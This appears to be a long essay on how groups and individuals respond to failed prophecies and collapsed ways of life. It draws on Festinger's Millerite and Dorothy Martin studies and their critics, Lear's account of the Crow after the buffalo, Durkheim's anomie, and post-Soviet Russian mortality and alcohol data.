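In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter used the Millerites as a historical example of what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has seen. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can end this discomfort by dropping the prophecy, but must then admit that the sacrifice was for nothing. Explaining the failure away avoids this admission but leaves doubts. Converting other people helps reduce those doubts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The psychologists therefore predicted that believers would recruit harder after a failure than before it.

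They expected this only of groups that met five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) listed in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*: members believe deeply, they have taken steps that are hard to undo, the prediction is specific, its failure is undeniable, and they have fellow believers to support them.

The psychologists found a suitable group near Chicago. Dorothy Martin, a housewife, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. The messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Laughead lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings. The three psychologists and several paid observers pretended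 to believe and joined the group. They made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

No saucer came, and early on 21 December Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned the newspapers and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and wait for the aliens again. The psychologists presented this as the surge in recruiting they had predicted. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads kept their faith, and they blamed legal trouble for the group's collapse soon afterwards.

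### What the researchers' own notes show

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan include a recently unsealed box of notes and transcripts. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Thomas Kelly, 2025) compares these with the published book and with UFO magazines of the time, and concludes that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it.

The group recruited for months before the predicted flood. Martin sent her messages to anyone who seemed interested, and parents and police objected to her work with local schoolchildren. According to the book, none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received Laughead's first announcement printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Festinger and Schachter themselves described a long session before the flood date in which members tried to convert five teenage boys, and called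 it "real proselytizing, working, pounding".

The psychologists also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the aliens had missed an earlier appointment, she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. In their book, the psychologists placed the salesman's visit in a period of little recruiting, but used the sergeant's to illustrate how much energy the group was putting into recruiting.

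The observers' interference is even more damaging. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, called him Brother Henry and told him he was a favourite son of God. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had burned every bridge and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing. She wrote the message saying the flood had been called off.

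Laughead's speech is probably the best description of dissonance in the affair, and he really had lost his job. But he gave it because a man he revered had asked him for reassurance. We can't tell whether he would have said anything like it unprompted, or whether Martin would have found her explanation without Riecken.

Other observers strengthened the group's beliefs. Liz Williams won the Laugheads' trust by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and she later faked messages from aliens for another member. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the visitor to stop investigating until she had spoken to her boss.

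An observer who visited on Christmas Day, after the prediction had failed, saw no leadership and no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught in California and the American Southwest as Sister Thedra. Her followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, and Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prediction in any of them.

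Kelly's case about the early recruiting and the interference is strong because it rests largely on what the researchers wrote at the time. His claim that belief died quickly is less secure. In hiding after Christmas, Martin still insisted that aliens had mingled with the crowd on Christmas Eve, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Laughead told the same magazine editor that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but it is also a small reinterpretation, much like Edson's. Martin's later silence shows that she stopped promoting the prophecy, but she may still have believed it.

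Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow, because Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs had deepened after the prophecy failed. He agreed that the study had ethical problems but didn't think they harmed the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seemed to think. On the LessWrong page *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter suggested that Kelly's critique partly defeats itself, because the psychologists' own prediction failed and they responded by explaining the failure away and winning converts to their theory. But dissonance is supposed to affect sincere believers. If the psychologists knew that their account was false, as Kelly thinks, they were being dishonest.

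Kelly and Gulyas disagree partly because they are asking about different beliefs. Kelly counts only belief in the flood prophecy and the message that excused its failure. Belief in aliens and psychic messages was common in UFO circles, and the Laugheads had held such beliefs before they met Martin. But this wider belief is the one that matters for motivation. Martin had built her life around receiving messages from space, and she kept doing so for decades. She lost most of her friends because the prediction failed, but she probably kept her organizing value concept.

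### What other groups did

Later researchers mostly did not find the surge in recruiting. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied about 135 Pentecostals who spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They reported in 1962 that the group did not try harder to win converts after leaving the shelters. Two studies that Kelly cites found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions.

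Balch and colleagues followed one group for much longer, in a study that Jon Stone reprinted in his collection *Expecting Armageddon* (2000). Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He predicted that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and his followers built shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets. Balch and two students spent the night of the 29th in the shelters with them. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen urged everyone to teach as never before and brought a large box of books to distribute, but nobody took any.

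Jensen and his later deputy Neal Chase did behave much as the theory predicts. They set twenty dates for disasters between 1980 and 1995, and after each failure they sent out press releases, including some to the Vatican and the United Nations. Ordinary members gradually lost interest. In 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to start to break up and bombard the earth, they suggested beforehand that he might be mistaken and went to work as usual the next morning. By the mid-1990s hardly anyone took the dates seriously. One official said that members had become "desensitized" and would be shocked if a prediction came true.

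These members kept going largely because of the life of the group. They held potluck dinners, started a choir and ran a television programme. They also set up a governing council to prepare for world government, and ran its meetings by formal rules of procedure, although the group probably had fewer than a hundred members. Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which more achievable aims crowd out the original one. It is close to persistence, but members still believed in Jensen's mission, so they had not lost all their justification for what they did.

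Melton had argued that such groups are never organised around a single prediction. Members also share other beliefs and friendships, which give them a reason to stay and help them explain the failure. He thought believers typically responded in two ways. One was "reaffirmation", in which they turned inward, prayed and comforted each other, as Edson's group did. The other was "spiritualization", in which they decided that the event had taken place invisibly. The groups described by Melton, and by Balch and colleagues, explained their failed predictions in various ways.

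| Group | What members expected | How they explained the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of Joanna Southcott, England, 1814 | Southcott, aged 64, would give birth to a holy child | God had taken the child to heaven straight from the womb |
| Millerites, 1844 | Christ would return to earth | Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary |
| Pentecostals in shelters, about 1960 | Nuclear war | They had misread the prophecies, and God was testing them and using them to warn others |
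| Universal Link, 1967 | A visible event involving "nuclear evolution" by Christmas | The change was under way in invisible cosmic energies |
| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Nuclear war | The prediction was a test, like Noah's early warnings of the flood |

An explanation for a failed prophecy works better if nobody can check it. George Turner explained the failure of Southcott's prophecy by saying that the child was in heaven. He then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when it didn't. A rival, John Wroe, won followers by leaving the date open. Many Lubavitch Hasidim, members of an Orthodox Jewish movement, had come to regard their leader, Menachem Mendel Schneerson, as the Messiah, and the movement faced a related problem when he died in 1994. The community has since included both people who still believe he is the Messiah and people who don't.

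Melton rejected the recruiting hypothesis but still assumed that believers need to get rid of dissonance. This seems reasonable, but people can reduce dissonance by leaving, setting a new date, deciding that the event happened in heaven or caring less about dates. The theory doesn't predict which of these they will choose, or what will motivate them once the discomfort has gone.

### How many groups survive

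Melton believed that a failed prophecy tends to strengthen a group. Lorne Dawson was more cautious in a 1999 review, excerpted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*. He called the results mixed but thought that many groups survive, for more complicated reasons than Festinger and his colleagues had given.

Kelly checked the five groups he understood Melton to be citing as survivors. Two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and he could not verify what became of another, which leaves one clear success. Dawson's list included a Canadian group that was already defunct, according to Dawson's own source. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argued that the most common outcome after a failed prophecy is that the group ends. Groups that relied on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's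 private revelations. This makes sense because Edson could search the Book of Hebrews for an answer, while Martin's followers had to wait for Martin to give them one.

Kelly blames the mistake on survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted long enough for someone to notice them. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups that predict the end of the world, 20 survive and 80 dissolve. Half of the survivors leave good records, because they have members, buildings and an interest in their own history, but only one in twenty of the dissolved groups does. A historian would then find good records of 10 survivors and 4 dissolved groups, and might conclude that about 70 percent of groups survive, when only 20 percent did.

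Records from within a group probably also overrepresent the people who stayed. The Adventists preserved Edson's account of the day after the Great Disappointment, while a Millerite who went back to the Methodists had little reason to write about it. Melton's argument has the same bias. He held that believers don't respond by admitting failure, and that people who see the failure as a reason to leave are outsiders or members who had not yet made up their minds. If anyone who leaves counts as not having been fully committed, committed believers will always appear to stay.

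Researchers can avoid much of this bias by choosing a group before its predicted date arrives. Festinger's team did this with Martin's group, which dissolved within weeks. Balch's team did it with Jensen's group, which still existed sixteen years later, although its branches in Wyoming and Arkansas had disbanded after 1980. Two groups are far too few to estimate a survival rate, and the observers had badly compromised one of them.

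### The people who left

These studies provide a little evidence about people who left. Some of Martin's followers remained in the New Age and UFO circles they had come from, and others gave money for her living expenses out of kindness, not to support her cause. One new recruit went out for a drink with her boyfriend after an early prediction failed and never returned to the group. Her evening sounds ordinary, but it is the closest example in these studies of a turn towards pleasure.

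Nobody left Jensen's sect for six months after the 1980 prophecy failed. Those who left later usually gave other reasons, such as disputes over doctrine or quarrels with other members, and in the 1990s many resented the new council's intrusion into their private lives. The failed prophecy may have weakened their attachment without their mentioning it, or they may have left for the reasons they gave.

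None of these accounts describes leavers who devoted themselves to pleasure or cared only about staying alive. This is only weak evidence against fallback, because nobody set out to measure it. Most leavers whose later lives we know something about found another church or stayed among people with similar beliefs. The Millerites who joined the Shakers come closest to rebuilding, though they remained Christians and still served God.

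### Changed facts and changed values

Edson changed a factual belief about what had happened on 22 October so that he could go on wanting what he had always wanted. This was not reinterpretation in the sense of the five outcomes, because he gave no value a new meaning. The Crow would have to ask what honour could mean once the life that defined it had ended, but Edson's explanation did not require him to ask what salvation could mean without Christ. Most of the other explanations in the table also change a factual belief. They show that people will change their beliefs about the world to protect a value, which suggests that the value motivates them strongly, but they don't show whether people can find a new meaning for a value whose object has gone.

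Jensen's followers came nearer to changing a value. In 1980, being prepared meant having a shelter, food and water. After the prediction failed, members said they had focused too much on physical preparation and had not been strong enough spiritually. Being prepared came to mean studying and living by Baha'i teachings, which someone could do without expecting a bomb on any particular day. But they still believed in God, in Jensen and in a coming kingdom, so they had reinterpreted one duty without giving up their worldview.

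## The Crow after the end of the buffalo hunt

By the end of the nineteenth century, the buffalo had disappeared from the northern Great Plains, wars between tribes had stopped, and the Crow had moved onto a reservation in Montana under pressure from the United States government. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear argued that the Crow lost both their livelihood and the concepts they had used to judge whether a life was going well. They could not protect their values by correcting a belief, as Edson had, because they hadn't been mistaken about anything.

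### War, honour and the coup stick

A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, which meant performing recognised feats against an enemy. In the feat at the centre of Lear's book, the warrior planted a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and had to hold that line or die. The blogger Vishal notes in *When the buffalo went away* that striking an enemy with the stick, seizing his weapons and stealing horses from his village also counted.

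In *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review of the book, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) sets out Lear's explanation for why the Crow prized this so highly. The Crow followed the herds, so their territory had no fixed border. The stick showed rivals where the border ran that day and forced them to recognise it.

Much of the rest of Crow life depended on war. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century and reported that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploit, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. Taylor contrasts this with a modern violinist who wakes up in a world without concerts. The violinist has lost what matters most to them but can still be a spouse, make money or join a church, and success at these doesn't depend on playing the violin.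 An ex-warrior still had children, but a large part of being a father had been teaching them to fight and hunt.

In the late 1920s the chief Plenty Coups, then about 80, told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer from Montana. The story stops when the buffalo disappear. Linderman urged him to go on, and Plenty Coups replied, "when the buffalo went away the hearts of my people fell to the ground". He said they could not lift them up again, and added, "After this nothing happened."

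Yet in those years he had taken up farming, led delegations to Washington to defend Crow land, and encouraged young people to go to university.

### Failing at a value and losing it

The obvious reading is that Plenty Coups was describing grief or depression. Lear set this aside and asked what would have to be the case for the remark to be literally true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A movement counts as a particular act only within a practice. Pushing a stick into the ground counts as planting a coup stick only where tribes fight over territory.
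2. On the reservation this practice had ended. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could not count a coup, or even try to and fail.
3. The Crow judged the importance of most other things by their connection with hunting and war.
4. So nothing that anyone did afterwards could be an event of the kind that made up a Crow life story. In this sense, nothing happened.

Lear illustrated the second step with a customer who orders her usual buffalo burger and learns that she ate the last one a week ago. She can't have what she wants, but she did order it. If restaurants no longer existed, nothing she said would count as ordering. A warrior who ran away from his stick was like the customer who could still order, because he failed by a standard he understood. His grandson on the reservation could neither meet that standard nor fall short of it.

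The Heidegger scholar Hubert Dreyfus objected in *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope* (2009) that both customers face the same kind of problem, since either could look back fondly on the days of buffalo burgers. He argued that a way of life becomes truly unintelligible only when people can no longer see why anyone wanted it, as when someone falls out of love and is baffled by the old attraction. Taggart's *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse* (2015) reports that Dreyfus thought fanaticism and nihilism were likely to follow this deeper kind of collapse.

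Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that people overlook the breakdown he had in mind because they treat it as a problem of theoretical understanding. *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008) summarises an earlier talk in which he distinguished theoretical from practical intelligibility, using the example of a future state that abolishes all intimacy. Marriage would still be theoretically intelligible there, since people might remember what it was, but it would no longer be practically intelligible, because nobody could make sense of their own life as a married one.

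| Situation | Crow example | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A warrior plants his stick and then runs | Try again |
| An obstacle | Soldiers turn back a war party | Wait for a better chance |
| Loss of the practice (Lear) | Tribes no longer fight, so a stick marks no border | Admire old coups, but not attempt one |
| Loss of the appeal (Dreyfus) | A Crow pacifist cannot see why anyone took scalps | Look back with embarrassment |

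Plenty Coups belongs in the third row. He told Linderman that he could say much more about war and horse-stealing, so he doesn't sound embarrassed by them. He still admired the same things, but admiring them no longer gave him anything to do. He also differs from Anna, who concludes that God was never there, because the coups he had counted were real and remained achievements. His case doesn't quite fit de Blanc's idea of an ontological crisis either, because the world itself changed, not just a model of it.

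### The dream of the chickadee

People usually work out what to do by starting from what they want to achieve or what a good person would do. If the Crow no longer had an idea of either, it is hard to see how they could have reasoned about their future. Lear's answer is that they were guided by a dream their chief Plenty Coups had as a boy.

When Plenty Coups was nine, he spent several days alone in the wild seeking a vision, as Crow boys customarily did. Shuvera's *The Chickadee Dream* describes the boy's vision of a storm that felled every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee sat. The Crow associated this small bird with listening and with learning from the successes and failures of others. Yellow-Bear, the wisest of the elders, took the dream to mean that white people would take over the country and the buffalo would vanish. He said that the tribes that fought the whites had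 all lost, but that the Crow might escape this and keep their lands by listening as the chickadee does.

Nader Chokr's review *Radical Hope* explains that, for Lear, the dream helped because cultures have a blind spot about their own destruction. Crow traditions taught a boy how to face defeat by the Sioux, but not what to do if there were no more battles. The dream let the tribe think about such an end in a form its members already respected. It also gave them a Crow model for what to do next. A young man who went to university to listen like the chickadee was following that model, not simply adopting the white man's idea of a good life.

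Courage then needed a new meaning, which makes it a clear case of reinterpretation. Philosophers would call the old concept "thick" because it was tied to particular acts, such as standing by one's stick. Lear followed Aristotle in treating courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness, but gave a thinner account that didn't require a battlefield. In this account, a coward is afraid to look at what is happening, and a rash person does something emotionally satisfying that makes things worse. A courageous person sees the situation clearly and acts well despite the risks, including the risk of being wrong about what is good.

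Lear called the accompanying attitude "radical hope", meaning hope for a good that the hopeful person does not yet have the concepts to understand. People can ordinarily describe what they hope for, such as a good harvest, but Plenty Coups could hope that the Crow would flourish again without being able to say what flourishing would consist of. Taylor accepted that such hope is possible, but was less sure that anyone could sustain it without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience.

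This hope probably had more content than Lear suggested. Yellow-Bear spoke of keeping the land, and so did Plenty Coups, who said the Crow had sided with the United States against the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho because no other course "might save our beautiful country for us". In an 1890 speech, which appears in the Montana Historical Society's *Hearing Native Voices* (2024), he asked for wagons, ploughs and mowing machines, and for ranchers on Crow land to pay Crow workers as much as white ones. These are ordinary, definite aims. A man can be motivated to defend his land before he knows what a good life there would look like, even if, as Lear could argue, keeping the land is only a means to that life. Plenty Coups's attachment to the land seems to have survived the end of the hunt intact, which makes this part of the story a case of persistence.

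### One chief's words

The testimony has several weaknesses. Plenty Coups spoke through a translator, as Toole notes in *Negotiating Evidence*. The Montana Historical Society warns that non-Indian translators often struggled with Crow and Sioux speeches, and sometimes edited or summarised them. Linderman was more careful than most because, according to the Society, he checked his interpreter's version using sign language. The remark also comes from a closing note in which Linderman explains why the story breaks off. Plenty Coups went on to say that there was little singing anywhere, and that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did. The remark could easily be a sad old man's polite refusal to continue.

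Plenty Coups described his dream to Linderman about seventy years after he had it, when everyone knew how things had turned out. He or the elders may have made the prophecy fit events more closely over the years. If so, the account is better evidence of how he later made sense of his choices than of what motivated them.

Lear partly answered this in an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*. He said he didn't know what Plenty Coups really meant and wasn't trying to find out. He was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was telling the truth. That is enough for the philosophical argument, which only needs such a loss to be possible. It is less useful for understanding what motivated the Crow, because for that we need to know what happened.

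Vishal quotes two other Crow of the same generation who said similar things. The warrior Two Leggings said of the reservation years that "nothing happened after that. We just lived." He probably meant that nothing worth telling had happened, though his second sentence, taken literally, might suggest that survival had replaced honour as a motive.

Pretty Shield, a medicine woman who also spoke to Linderman, said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." She had just told him how a granddaughter ran off to a dance with a young man Pretty Shield thought was bad. She followed the girl a long way, brought her home and beat her with a saddle strap. In her day, she said, the Crow never struck a child. She was confused and no longer had a way of bringing up children that worked, but she still had things to live for. She wanted to protect the girl, and she was ashamed of the beating because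 she still held the old rule against hitting children. Nobody appears to have taught her granddaughter to value coups, and the testimony of three old people can't show how the young felt.

### Sitting Bull's refusal

Sitting Bull, the Hunkpapa Sioux leader, faced the same loss of the buffalo but thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. In the winter of 1876–77 he said that his people were poor but free, and that if they had to die, they would die defending their rights. According to The Christian Century, Lear held that the destruction was so complete that even dying a Crow death no longer made sense, but Sitting Bull evidently still thought that the old kind of courage, and a Sioux death, made sense.

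Lear didn't say whether Plenty Coups or Sitting Bull was right, and insisted that both deserve respect. He wanted to show only that Plenty Coups's choice could count as courage instead of surrender or wishful thinking. Taylor thought Lear's own argument favoured Plenty Coups, who saw the situation more clearly. But Sitting Bull could also call on his people's traditions, and the two men reached different answers despite sharing a way of life on the Plains. As with Dai's robot, somebody had to decide how the old terms applied to the new circumstances.

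Sitting Bull returned from Canada and surrendered in 1881 because, he explained, his followers were weary of cold and hunger and wished to see their brothers and their old home. He still thought that living on government rations on reservations made young men lazy and drunken. So hunger and homesickness overrode an ideal of honour that he still understood and held. This matters for the fallback hypothesis because people on a reservation who seem to live mainly for food and safety may simply be short of both.

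### Hunger, confinement and lost concepts

The Crow lost their main food, their freedom to travel, much of their power to govern themselves and the practice of war, mostly at about the same time. Any of these losses could make people listless even if they understood their old values perfectly. Taylor lists demoralisation, drug and alcohol abuse, domestic violence and children leaving school as consequences of closing down a culture. He gives no figures, and he also blames badly run reservations and programmes imposed by outsiders.

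Lear's distinction between practical intelligibility and states of mind only partly answers this objection. Hunger can't refute his claim, because whether anyone can count a coup doesn't depend on how anyone feels. But for the same reason, the claim doesn't predict how people will feel, and his argument would be just as sound if most of the Crow had been cheerful. Lear said in his 2008 talk that people can relate to such a breakdown in many psychological ways. Despair is one, and Plenty Coups's hope is another.

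### New ways of counting coups

Chokr asked whether later history vindicated Plenty Coups. The Crow kept much of their land, but perhaps they survived "by no longer being Crow in any recognizable and respectable way". Lear's best reply is that some old practices came back. A review also titled *Radical Hope* (2009) says Lear ended the book with the Crow ceremony for returning warriors, which had lapsed but became relevant again when Crow soldiers came home from American wars, from the First World War to Iraq and Afghanistan. This revival didn't require much reinterpretation, since the soldiers had been to war. It also began while Plenty Coups was still alive, which makes it harder to believe that Crow ideas of military honour no longer applied to anything.

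A later example comes from *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors*, an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum that Lear helped to bring about. Apsáalooke is the Crow's own name for themselves. The curator, Nina Sanders, was the first Crow to curate an exhibition there, and she struggled for a year over how to design it and who would make the decisions. At a ceremony to celebrate it, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear said he had watched the concept come back to life, in a use of the phrase that Plenty Coups could never have imagined.

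He was not a neutral observer, and the remark may have been only a compliment. Sanders also did the work before anyone called it a coup, so the new meaning can't have kept her going that year unless she already thought of it that way herself. It would be better evidence if younger Crow now took on such work to count coups.

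## Societies whose shared order collapsed

The evidence about the Crow comes from what a few old people said. Modern states also keep records of how many people die each year from suicide, accidents and drink. These records cover whole populations but don't include what anyone believed. When a state collapses, people usually lose jobs, savings and hospital care too, so a rise in deaths may have little to do with lost beliefs.

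### Durkheim on wants without limits

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the best-known account of what happens when a society's norms fail. In *Suicide* (1897) he began with the fact that suicides rise in financial crises. Vienna had 141 suicides in 1872 and 216 in 1874, at the height of a crisis that began in 1873. Durkheim argued that poverty was not the cause, because very poor places such as Ireland and Calabria had few suicides, and suicides also rose when living conditions improved. Wheat was cheaper in Prussia in 1850 than at any other time between 1848 and 1881, yet suicides rose by 13 percent that year. After Italy completed its unification in 1870, wages went up and bread became cheaper, but suicides rose by 36 percent between 1871 and 1877. He concluded that any abrupt change in the social order, even one for the better, makes suicide more likely.

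To explain this, Durkheim compared people with animals. A horse that has eaten enough stops eating, because its body sets the limit. Human bodily needs have limits too, but most human wants are not bodily. Nothing in a clerk's body or mind determines how large a house is large enough. Without some other limit, every rise in salary makes him want another, and he gets no closer to being satisfied. Durkheim thought the clerk couldn't set the limit himself, because people willingly accept a limit only if they think it just, and they need an authority they respect to tell them what is just. Society has this authority. In ordinary times, public opinion gives each occupation a rough idea of how well its members can expect to live, and a clerk who lives about that well is content.

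Durkheim argued that economic crashes and booms both disrupt the norms that regulate what people want and expect. A ruined banker must live on less than he has learned to expect, and society can't quickly teach him to expect less. A man who suddenly becomes rich no longer knows what it is reasonable to want. Durkheim called this loss of regulation anomie. He thought it was permanent in trade and industry, because religion had lost most of its power and governments now treated prosperity as the highest aim.

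Anomie is therefore quite different from a return to basic drives. Hunger has a natural limit, but Durkheim expected people without norms to crave wealth, novelty and "nameless sensations" that stop pleasing them once familiar, rather than settle for food, sex and safety. This overlaps with Frankl's will to pleasure, but an anomic person should look restless and ambitious and get little enjoyment from what they obtain. Durkheim also denied that the wish to survive is an independent motive. He thought it results from all of a person's other tendencies and weakens when they go unsatisfied, which would mean it can't take over when they fail.

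Anomie also differs from a loss of meaning, though people often treat the two as one. Durkheim used a separate category, egoistic suicide, for people so weakly attached to any group that their activity lacks "object and meaning", whereas anomic people have plenty of aims. He expected to find egoistic suicide mainly among intellectuals and anomic suicide mainly in business. Anna, who has lost God but not her sense of how much money is enough, would be at greater risk of egoistic suicide.

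His figures support all this less well than he thought. He blamed a financial crisis for a jump in suicides in Frankfurt in 1874, and then blamed prosperity for a 90 percent rise between 1875 and 1886 in Prussia, which included Frankfurt. If both good and bad times count as disturbances, the theory can explain almost any year. Suicides in France were also rising by about 2 percent a year over the long run, so a rise during a boom may need no special cause.

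The American sociologist Robert Merton revised the theory in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), dropping the idea that people's appetites are naturally insatiable. Two Indian university lectures, NPTEL's *The Sociology of Anomie* and *Merton's Theory of Anomie*, summarise the change. In his view, a culture teaches people both what to strive for and which ways of striving are acceptable. Many people have little chance of succeeding in the acceptable ways, and some of them break the rules. For example, a man might sell stolen car parts because he can't find a job that would support his family. He has kept his goal and changed only the means, though a neighbour may think his values have collapsed.

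### Russian deaths before and after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russians lost an official worldview, and over the next few years many also lost their jobs, wages and savings. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) describes hyperinflation, months of unpaid wages and a temporary breakdown of law and order on the streets. The state also gave up its controls on alcohol almost overnight, and small kiosks began selling it cheaply in every city.

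Russian men's life expectancy at birth fell by 6.2 years between 1990 and 1994, to 57.6, as Leon, Chenet and colleagues (1997) noted in *Huge variation in Russian mortality rates 1984-94*. Suicide rose by 60 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Jukkala, Stickley and colleagues (2017) in *Age, period and cohort effects on suicide mortality in Russia, 1956−2005*. Death rates began to recover surprisingly soon, and by 1998 they had returned to the level of the early 1980s, as Shkolnikov, McKee and Leon (2001) reported in *Changes in life expectancy in Russia in the mid-1990s*.

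| Years | Events | Deaths and life expectancy | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–84 | Stable Soviet rule | Life expectancy slowly fell | Rose steadily from the mid-1960s |
| 1984–87 | Campaign against alcohol from 1985 | Deaths from nearly all major causes fell | Fell by almost 40 percent by 1986 |
| 1987–91 | The campaign lapsed | Deaths rose again; men's life expectancy was 63.8 in 1990 | Rose slowly |
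| 1991–94 | End of the Soviet Union, economic crisis, cheap alcohol | Men's life expectancy fell to 57.6 | Rose by 60 percent |
| 1994–98 | Some adaptation to the new conditions | Death rates returned to early-1980s levels | Generally fell from 1995 |
| 1998–2003 | A currency crisis wiped out savings | Life expectancy fell back | Generally fell |
| 2003–17 | New controls on alcohol, better medical care | Men gained about nine years of life expectancy | 19.7 per 100,000 people in 2011 |

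A counting error is unlikely to explain most of the rise in recorded death rates in the early 1990s. If officials had underestimated the population amid the chaos, the death rate from every cause would have appeared to rise. Leon and colleagues found that deaths from accidents, violence, infections and heart disease rose sharply, while deaths from cancer hardly changed.

The suicide rates in the table are hard to explain by loss of belief. Suicide rose for about twenty years while the Soviet order was secure, and its largest fall came in the mid-1980s, when nobody had found a new worldview. Gorbachev's political reforms may have given people hope, and some researchers credit them with part of the fall, but vodka had also become much harder to buy.

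### The part played by alcohol

Gorbachev's government cut alcohol production, closed shops, raised prices and made home distilling a crime. *Suicide* does not discuss this kind of change, in which the state restricts one pleasure and leaves the rest of the social order alone. Wasserman found that women's suicide rate in the Soviet Union fell by 19.3 percent between 1984 and 1990, according to the review *Impact of Alcohol Policies on Suicidal Behavior*. Wasserman attributed 27 percent of women's suicides in the year before the campaign to alcohol.

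Danilova and colleagues studied how closely life expectancy followed drinking. They used deaths from alcohol poisoning as an index of how many people were drinking dangerously, because official sales figures left out home-made alcohol and products such as medicinal tinctures, which people also drank. Poisonings never made up more than 2 percent of all deaths, so they couldn't change life expectancy much by themselves. Between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in alcohol poisoning deaths and in life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95 for men and −0.94 for women. Each additional poisoning death per 100,000 men was associated with a loss of about 0.13 years of male life expectancy.

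Even with a correlation this strong, a further cause, such as unemployment, could have both driven people to drink and harmed their health in other ways. Studies of individuals help address this problem. A team led by David Zaridze asked the families of about 50,000 people who had died in three Siberian cities how much their relatives had drunk. *Alcohol and mortality in Russia* (Zaridze, Lewington and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's next study, which questioned 200,000 living adults and followed them until 2010. Among men who smoked and had no earlier disease, the risk of dying between 35 and 54 was 16 percent for those who drank less than one half-litre bottle of vodka a week and 35 percent for those who drank three or more.

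Zaridze's team used the interviews with families to attribute 59 percent of men's deaths and 33 percent of women's deaths between ages 15 and 54 to alcohol. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016*, part of an international project that estimates causes of death in every country, gives much lower estimates of 34.4 and 20.1 percent for ages 15 to 49. Its researchers pointed out that people may drink more in Siberian cities than elsewhere in Russia, and they thought Zaridze's team had greatly overestimated how much drinking raises the risk of fatal injury. Even by the lower estimate, alcohol caused about a third of deaths among young and middle-aged men.

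But alcohol doesn't explain all of the swings in mortality. Leon and colleagues were surprised that these were as large for women, in relative terms, as for men. Russian women drink far less than men, so their death rates should have changed less if cheap vodka were the only cause. After 2003, men gained about 3.5 years of life expectancy associated with falling alcohol deaths, and another 5.4 years that were not. Danilova and colleagues linked this second gain mostly to lower death rates among old people, which they credited to better emergency care for heart disease and better control of smoking and blood pressure. Ordinary state services can therefore change death rates a great deal without any change in people's outlook.

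### Privatisation and unemployment

Mortality rose in most formerly communist European countries, but by very different amounts. All of them had lost the same official ideology, so that loss can't explain the differences by itself. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 from 1989 to 2002 to see whether economic policy explained the differences. A country counted as a mass privatiser if it had moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to managers and workers.

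The study found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in men's death rates, after allowing for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other differences between countries. Male unemployment rose by 56 percent, which the study suggested as one reason for the deaths. Soviet and East European firms often provided much more than wages, so a man who lost his job might also lose his clinic and his holidays.

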